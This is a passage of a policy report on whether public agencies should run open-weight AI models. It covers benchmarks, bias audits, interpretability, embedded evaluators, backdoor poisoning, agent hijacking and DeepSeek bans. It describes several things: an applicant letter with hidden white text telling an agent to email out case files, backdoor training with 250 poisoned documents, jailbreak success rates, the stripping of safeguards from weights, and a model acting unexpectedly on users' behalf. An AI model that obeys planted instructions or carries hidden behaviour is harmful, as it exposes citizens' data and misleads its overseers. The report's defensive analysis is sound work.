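Artificial Analysis's own results are more useful here. On its GDPval-AA test of professional work, K3 had an Elo rating of 1,668, Fable 5 had 1,760 and GLM-5.2 had 1,514. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of answers, and on the usual scale

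chance that A's work wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A judge would therefore prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63 per cent of the time, and to GLM-5.2's about 80 per cent of the time. K3 is clearly behind but would win more than a third of its comparisons with Fable 5.

Moonshot concedes that K3 has "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. That would be a serious fault in an agent that handles benefit claims, so an agency would need to limit what K3 could do without approval.

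### Software security

A week after Kimi K3's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the leading closed models at finding ways into computer systems. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see, but its headline went too far given the cyber results.

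ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

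Task length seems to matter in security work too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow security tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for earlier open-weight models.

These tests measure skill at attacking systems, which an agency could also use to find flaws in its own systems before criminals do. The practical gap for that work may be smaller than the measured one, because the two institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July break-in. Whether capable open weights help attackers more than defenders is a separate question.

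### Language and long documents

Some small models in MÖVE did not reliably write in German. Gemma2 2B produced German summaries only 42 per cent of the time, and EuroLLM 1.7B, a model designed for European languages, did so 46 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so at least 99 per cent of the time, so an agency doesn't need a very large model to avoid this problem.

German is also one of the better-supported languages. The gap could be wider for a language with little text online, but the example of Cape Verdean Creole in Boston shows that an agency can't assume a closed product will do better. Dalerci and colleagues point out that translating an existing benchmark doesn't solve the problem either, because a question about American civics is still irrelevant to a German official after translation.

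A model that does well on short documents can do much worse on long ones. Qwen3 4B ranked first of 39 models on questions about short administrative texts. On questions about legal texts averaging 5,500 words, it ranked 20th, and its score for factual correctness fell from 0.557 to 0.291. A housing office that tested it only on one-page letters might choose it and then get poor answers about tenancy law.

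### What benchmark scores leave out

Private questions are the best protection against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. MÖVE used several private datasets that its team had built. Without them, 16 of the 39 models would have moved by at least five places in the question-answering ranking. Dalerci and colleagues did not test for contamination, and these shifts don't prove it. The private questions covered different subjects from the rest, and some sets were so small that chance could have moved a model several places.

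The wording of the prompt can also change a ranking. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 models three versions of the instructions for summarising EU laws. Some models moved by up to seven places, though the groups at the top and bottom stayed much the same. An agency should therefore test a model with the prompt it intends to use.

A single score also counts all mistakes equally. Hung separates confident fabrication from an honest refusal to answer, because a simple test counts both as failures but only fabrication misleads anyone. Wrong decisions can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose two models each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 hardship loan cases. One wrongly refuses 40 applicants and wrongly approves 10, while the other wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 40. If a wrongful refusal does €1,000 of harm and a wrongful approval €200, the first model causes €42,000 of harm and the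 second €18,000, although both are 95 per cent accurate.

An agency can test a model on the agency's own past cases to see which mistakes the model makes, but it may need more cases than it expects. With 500 labelled cases, the difference between the 4 and 6 per cent error rates in the earlier loan example is about one and a half standard errors, so a ministry could easily miss it. The ministry would need about 1,900 cases per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it tested both models on the same cases and they tended to fail on the same ones.

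## Does access to the weights make a system accountable?

An agency that has tested a local model on its own past cases knows roughly how often the model is wrong, but it still has to answer to the people affected. The weakest step in the argument for open weights is the assumption, which supporters sometimes make, that an agency can answer for its decisions once it has the weights on its own server.

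Access to the weights helps. An auditor with a copy can read the probability that the model gave each possible answer, rerun an old case with one fact changed, and record the network's internal activity, all without the supplier's permission. This independence matters because a developer who knows what an auditor will test can change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues warned in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). But someone still has to carry out the audit, and much of that work doesn't require the weights.

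### Testing whether a name matters

Suppose a ministry uses a model to recommend whether to grant housing benefit, and a charity suspects the model treats applicants with foreign-sounding names worse. An auditor takes 1,000 past applications and makes two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's name and anything that reveals it, such as an email address. She runs both copies through the model with the ministry's full prompt.

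The two recommendations match in 940 pairs. In 42 pairs the model recommends refusing only the applicant with the foreign-sounding name, and in 18 it recommends refusing only the other one. If names made no difference, the 60 mismatches should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 300 audits. The model recommends about 24 more refusals per 1,000 applications when the name sounds foreign. The auditor should also test some pairs of identical applications, because sampling and rounding change a few recommendations even when the names are the same.

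This test needs only black-box access, which means sending text in and reading what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage for hosted models, because the test covers the supplier's hidden prompt and filters, which an auditor with only the weights would miss. That guarantee no longer holds if the supplier has updated or retired the version that made the decisions.

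An auditor who can see the model's output probabilities can detect smaller effects. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 41 per cent with one name and 48 per cent with the other. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the ministry approves both applications and the name test shows no difference. With the probabilities, the auditor sees the gap after running each copy once. With only the answers, she has to use random sampling and run each copy about 400 times before the gap reaches two standard errors. Reading the probabilities works less well for a model that reasons at length first, because the final probability then depends on what the model wrote in that run.

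She does need the network's internal activity to find out how the name affects the recommendation. She can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity which kind of name the application contained. Casper and colleagues describe a similar test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could determine from the internal activity whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of equal treatment than any number of matching answers.

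The same argument works badly for names. A probe will almost certainly find the name because it is in the application, but that doesn't show that the name influenced the recommendation. To test that, the auditor would have to copy the activity that carries the name from one run into the other and see whether the recommendation changes. The result could show an engineer where to make a repair, but the figures of 42 and 18 are more useful to a rejected applicant.

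| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do recommendations change with the name? | Black-box access to the same version |
| Does the name shift close cases that end the same way? | Output probabilities, or hundreds of repeated runs |
| Which parts of the network carry the effect? | The weights, or a service that runs such tests for her |
| Did the training data cause it? | The training data, and probably some retraining to check |
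| Did officials follow the biased recommendations? | The ministry's own records |

### Why Casper and colleagues want more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues mainly object that a black-box test can't rule out faults. The auditor can find a fault by trying an input that triggers it, but she can't try every input, so a clean result means only that the inputs she tried revealed no fault. A model could, for example, pass the name test and still penalise certain postcodes.

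White-box access, which includes access to the weights, helps an auditor find a model's failures. The auditor can calculate how strongly each part of an input pushes the model towards a given answer, and use that to construct inputs that make it fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person would almost never find them by guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether a harmful ability that the developer trained away comes back.

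Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Published weights include none of this information. An auditor who knows, for instance, that an unrepresentative group rated a model's answers during training can look for the biases that group probably passed on.

These are good arguments about rare failures and deliberately hidden faults. They matter less for the housing benefit audit, which looks for a pattern across thousands of ordinary applications, which the ministry has on file. A ministry would have much more reason to want white-box tests if it worried that an applicant might plant odd phrases in a form to get approved.

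Later experiments provide some evidence on both sides. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a summary of new research, describes an exercise in which teams of auditors tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The team with ordinary API access failed. Another team, which had the training data and could sample from the model without restrictions, succeeded by writing the start of the model's answer. They made it look like private notes about what not to mention, and the model continued the notes.

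That result supports deeper access, but only partly supports open weights. Anyone running a local model can start its answers in this way, but hardly any open-weight developer publishes the training data. A later comparison of eight techniques found that searching the data was among the most effective, along with a tool that splits the model's internal activity into separate features. Some black-box methods were also promising, such as getting the model to speak as a different character who has the same knowledge but is less inclined to hide it. The auditors already knew the answer, so the comparison probably overstates how well every method works.

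Casper and colleagues propose audits that don't require developers to publish anything. A supplier could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires it. An agency that has downloaded a model can test it without waiting for the law to require access or the supplier to grant it.

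### What anyone can learn from the weights

Reading a model's weights is not enough to explain its decisions. The developers of closed models have the weights, the training data and large research teams, and they can't yet explain decisions reliably.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how the company's models work internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. He said the company increasingly needs such research to catch misbehaviour in training and use and to investigate its causes. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

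Partial methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are improving. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Lindsey reports that the company now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, but he says they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. An agency would be unwise to put such a translation in a refusal letter, because the claimant could fairly ask how anyone knows it is correct.

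A model's written reasoning is not a dependable account of how it reached an answer, and Lindsey's reasons for the change of direction suggest that it may become even less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey sees this as a reason to work faster on methods for inspecting models' internal activity.

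The weights are becoming more valuable to researchers, but they are still nearly useless for explaining one person's benefit decision. AISI, the UK institute that helped to test Kimi K3, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. A ministry with two engineers isn't going to solve a problem that these teams haven't, but it can run the name test next week.

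### Disclosure without release

Defenders of closed models propose that developers disclose more and let trusted outsiders check the rest, but the evidence on voluntary disclosure is discouraging. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their data, models and effects. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition (December 2025).

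The 17-point drop overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter in 2025, and four of the 13 companies were new to the index, scoring 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 50. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. These falls are harder to excuse, because IBM scored 95 under the same stricter indicators, the highest score in the index's history. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

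Publishing weights doesn't make a developer open about everything else. The five open-weight developers had a higher average transparency score than the eight closed ones, but Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32) and Meta were all in the bottom half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that scores depend mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, because the industry has no common incentive. In 2025, 30 per cent of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

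System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's tests and known faults, fill part of the gap. Developers can include unfavourable findings in them. For example, Lindsey's point about Claude Mythos 5.2 solving problems without visible reasoning comes from the model's system card. But the developer chooses which tests to run and how much to report, and it has no reason to test a ministry's housing benefit prompt.

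### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers went further and let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators, however, could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

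METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competing developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how important it is, but they can't check the reasoning.

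METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider with only black-box access would have struggled to reach that judgement, and a company would have been slow to volunteer it.

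OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

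Two of the assessors have described their terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo is allowed to say publicly what limited its work, and considers this right essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

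### Whose questions the evaluators answer

A government that depends on OpenAI or Anthropic should want to know the answers to these questions. A ministry would be right to reconsider a supplier if Apollo found that its models were undermining their own controls. But even if none of the evaluators found a problem, the ministry still wouldn't know whether its housing benefit prompt disadvantages people with foreign-sounding names. The bias might come from the ministry's own wording, or from an instruction to look for "inconsistencies" that the model applies more harshly to unfamiliar names.

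Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company monitors and controls a model often matters as much to safety as the model does. The paper is about AI companies, but the point applies at least as well to a benefits office. An evaluator at OpenAI can't see whether a caseworker in another country has ten minutes or 30 seconds to check a recommendation.

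Evaluators inside a company could still run checks that agencies can't run themselves. They could confirm that a dated version hasn't changed, read the hidden text that the supplier adds to requests, and test whether a filter rejects some kinds of applicant more often. Of the supplier's secrets, these affect government decisions most directly, and checking them would take much less time than studying whether a model is scheming. A large customer such as the US General Services Administration could ask for such checks in its contracts. The evaluator would need permission to share the results with an agency, and ideally with a court.

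### When the fault lies with the office

In the housing benefit example, the bias comes from the model. The ministry could reduce it by removing names before the application reaches the model, which works with any hosted service, or by fine-tuning the model, which is easier with the weights. Unstable answers and invented facts also come from the model. The supplier causes other failures when it retires the version that made a decision or hides an instruction that influenced it, and a local copy prevents these.

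Other failures would have happened with any model, including the invented football match in the West Midlands Police evidence and the missing entries in Britain's public register of algorithmic tools. Houston's teachers faced both kinds of problem, because SAS kept its method secret and the school district didn't check the scores.

Suppose 5,000 people with foreign-sounding names apply for housing benefit each year. At 24 extra refusals per 1,000, about 120 of them would be refused because of the model's bias if officials followed its recommendations. With the weights alone, the ministry could prove that it had treated these people unfairly, but it couldn't identify them. To find them, it must have kept the applications and the model's answers so that it can rerun the refusals. To put things right, it also needs caseworkers with the time and authority to decide those cases again, and it has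 to reopen them even if the deadline for appeals has passed.

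## Are open weights secure enough for government?

An agency that wants to rerun old decisions has good reason to keep a model's weights on its own server, but its security staff may object. They may worry that data will leave the agency, that the model has undetected biases or hidden behaviour, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse a model anyone can download.

Local deployment keeps the agency's prompts away from the developer. It does not remove hidden behaviour, which is part of the weights the agency copies. It also does not affect misuse, because criminals can run their own copies whether or not the agency does.

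### How data can still leave

A weights file is a list of numbers and can't send data anywhere. A question typed into DeepSeek's app goes to servers in China, but the same question put to DeepSeek's weights on a computer with no internet connection stays on that computer. The software around the weights needs more care. Some older file formats can run a program when somebody opens the file, so an agency should insist on formats that hold only numbers and should read any code that comes with the model.

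Data can also leave through the tools an agency gives a model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, calls it agent hijacking when someone hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. A benefits office is an easy target because it has to read whatever applicants send. A claimant's letter could contain a line of white text telling the model to email the last 50 case files to an outside address. If the model can send email and follows the instruction, the files will leave the office even if the model runs locally. The office could prevent this by not letting the model send email.

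### How little text it takes to plant a backdoor

Someone who can add text to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, tested that assumption. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training data. The main backdoor was a trigger phrase that made the model write gibberish. It took 250 poisoned documents to compromise the models at every size, even though the largest had trained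 on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up fewer than two of every million training tokens. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The result may not carry over to the models that agencies use. Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. A backdoor that made a model approve certain benefit claims would probably be harder to plant through web pages, and a developer's later training might weaken it. But an attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor more easily. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. An agency that used such a model to screen its alerts could dismiss a real break-in as a false alarm.

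An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in a model has to get documents into its training data without the developer noticing. The developer could train one in directly, and so could anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and uploads the result under a respectable name.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find any of this. If an agency runs n test cases and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that

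failure rate on similar cases < about 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. That is reassuring about accidental faults, but it is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker can type the trigger whenever she likes instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the results apply to a copy on an agency's server.

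Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

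The hijacking result should worry a government office more than the jailbreak result. A caseworker is unlikely to ask the office's model for help with malware, but the model processes letters from strangers every day, and any of them could contain instructions meant to hijack it.

CAISI carried out the evaluation under a White House plan that directs it to assess the models of "adversaries", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". Those are reasons to look closely at the choice of tests, but not to dismiss the results, because the weights are public and other researchers can rerun the public tests on the same models.

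Such findings can go out of date quickly. An agency that concluded in 2025 that Chinese models are easily hijacked would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 nine months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks on each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had software search for new attacks adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. That ranking is tentative because the second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

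Political bias depends on the language as well as the model. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November with a larger set of questions, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. This matters a great deal for a foreign ministry that summarises Chinese newspapers, but probably much less for a council that sorts planning responses in English.

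### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 could write less secure programs when a prompt included details about the customer that were irrelevant to the programming. Without those details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

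CrowdStrike used the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused this. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model had learned to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected its code. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and CrowdStrike did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage. The Tibet figure is one of the worst from a long list of combinations, so chance may account for part of the increase.

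Even so, the experiment is the best illustration so far of why passing a test on neutral prompts isn't enough. An aid agency that worked with Tibetan refugees would have received worse code than it expected from its own tests. With no politically sensitive words in the prompt, almost one in five of R1's programs still had serious flaws, which a team would have installed if it had skipped a security review.

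### Whether a closed model is easier to check

CAISI and CrowdStrike found weaknesses and biases, which are different from a planted backdoor. An agency can't rule out a backdoor in a closed model either. Suppliers of closed models also train on text from the web, so poisoned documents could get into their data. Their customers can't examine the weights, and a supplier can replace the version a customer has tested. The D.C. Circuit accepted a fear of this kind when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

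An advantage of open weights is that everyone tests the same file. If a university in Seoul finds a backdoor trigger, a ministry in Vienna can compare hashes and learn within minutes that its copy has the same fault. Auditors can also look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, although no method can yet prove that a model is free of backdoors. With a fully open model such as Apertus, they can search the training data too, but finding 250 poisoned documents among 15 trillion tokens is difficult unless they already know the trigger.

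The supplier of a closed model can check things that its customers can't, including the training data and which employees had access to it. It could also lose its contract, and a court can order it to produce records. An agency usually has less legal power over the developer of an open-weight model, and little if the developer is foreign and the agency downloaded the model for free, but it usually has better evidence about how the model behaves. With either kind of model, the safest course for a system that decides benefit claims is to limit what the model can do without a person's approval, since that limit works even if the tests missed something.

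### Misuse of models released to everyone

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can undo that training, and the developer can't add a filter to a copy on another person's machine or take the copy back. CAISI points out that this is true even if the model's refusals hold up against prompts designed to get around them. It tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so a determined attacker could get at least as much help as the results show.

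Those refusals were already inconsistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes a recent attack in which someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committee cites, the attacker used a DeepSeek model and an open-source security testing tool developed in China. The attacker would still have had the model if every South Korean ministry had refused to install DeepSeek's models.

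Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too and often can't get the necessary help from a hosted one, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. Defenders also have access to their own source code and the right to fix it, which attackers lack.

The size of that advantage depends on how fast an organisation repairs its systems. The committee reports that an American developer found Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but its finding is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a six to seven month gap in cybersecurity. A large software company with early access to the best closed models can find and repair many flaws in five months. A hospital or town council that updates its software once a year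 can't, and it may have no staff who could use an open-weight model for defence.

### Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The public learned of this only in October, as Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes in detail Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued, and the notice the government published on 20 October.

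The legal basis for excluding a supplier is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit considered in the Anthropic case. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of officials reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence's office for intelligence agencies.

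The order does not cover the civilian agencies' national security systems. A separate law from December 2025 dealt with DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The order also doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had already blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) lists other earlier bans by the US Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State.

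Most of DHS's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when people open an account, and prompts from American officials could reach the Chinese authorities. DHS also cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It wrote only one thing about the weights, that the models "themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes that DHS did not allege that federal data had been breached.

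The ban covers much more than those reasons do. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server sends nothing to China and doesn't use the iPhone app, but the weights are clearly a DeepSeek product, so it would have to delete them or get an exception. The ban could even apply to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and tests DeepSeek's models by running their weights on its own cloud servers.

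The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. It surely includes a document search tool that contains DeepSeek's weights, and it may include an American company's model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers. Taken literally, it could also cover an ordinary payroll program if a programmer had used DeepSeek to write part of it, although none of the stated risks would apply. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers serving software such as the popular program vLLM, which can use fast arithmetic routines that DeepSeek published even when it is running an American model. Journalists have paraphrased the phrase differently, with Farrell writing of services developed using the app and Bot Mutiny of products built on DeepSeek implementations.

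Agencies had 60 days to apply in writing for an exception. They had to give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on essential work, and describe any other protections they could use. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, decides on these requests. Counting from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a software company that sells to them may not have known about it before the deadline. DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and flag unusual activity until they finish removing the products.

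China objected on the day of publication. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against any actions that cause China substantive harm. In their reported comments, neither ministry addressed the point about Chinese law and access to data.

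Chinese analysts also told Zhang that the ban would make AI more expensive for American agencies. The evidence on this is mixed. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But Chinese models have handled more than 30 per cent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 2026, so those companies evidently see some saving. DHS published no estimate of the cost. One of the analysts, Ma Jihua, said that Washington can keep these models out of federal agencies but can't stop others from running them, a point that American critics of open weights would accept.

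### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on a large scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It says they used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and to hide who was making the requests. It also repeats the White House's accusation, which Moonshot had denied, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

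The three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the breach of suppliers' terms and the loss of American technological leadership. These objections concern how the companies made their models and don't show that a finished model is dangerous to run. An agency that uses these models should still take the objections seriously, since they could lead to sanctions or further bans.

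One of the advisory's recommendations could harm honest users of closed models. The agencies advise American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. They list new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage as one warning sign. A researcher who opens an account and sends 20,000 similar prompts in one night would look much like that. If the supplier's software mistook her for a distiller, it could deliberately give her slightly worse answers, and she would have no way to know. The supplier could not alter her answers this way if she ran the model on her own machine.

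### The House report and the question of origin

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They received classified briefings, along with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

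The chairmen compare this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They expect AI to be harder to remove, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

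That is a good argument for keeping records of provenance, and the report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". The comparison is weaker as an argument about cost, because a carrier had to send engineers up thousands of towers, whereas a ministry with a tested fallback can swap one model for another on the same server. The chairmen reply that replacing a model can take months of work, which is true for a company that has built many products on it.

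The committees also warn that a Chinese model's behaviour may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The research on poisoning supports this warning, but that research applies to models from any country.

The report's first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", follows from its finding that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. Its main objection is therefore to where the models come from. But it also warns that people can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An equally capable American model with public weights would have the same weakness, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service could download it just as easily.

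| Concern | DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek's weights on an isolated agency server | American weights on an isolated agency server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders poisoned the training data | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The Chinese state influenced the developer | Possible, and could change at any time | Possible, but fixed at download | Unlikely |
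| Criminals can run a copy without safeguards | Yes, because the weights are public | Yes | Yes |

Only the concerns about Chinese servers and Chinese state influence are specific to Chinese models, and local deployment removes the first. The concern about influence is reasonable for a foreign ministry or a power grid, but it is harder to see why it should stop a national park from using a Chinese model on an isolated server to sort visitors' comments.

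The chairmen of the American committees write that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions. An Austrian ministry could say the same about American models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude. If it used a hosted model, it would also be sending its prompts to a company that American law can compel to hand them over.

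## How agencies choose between models

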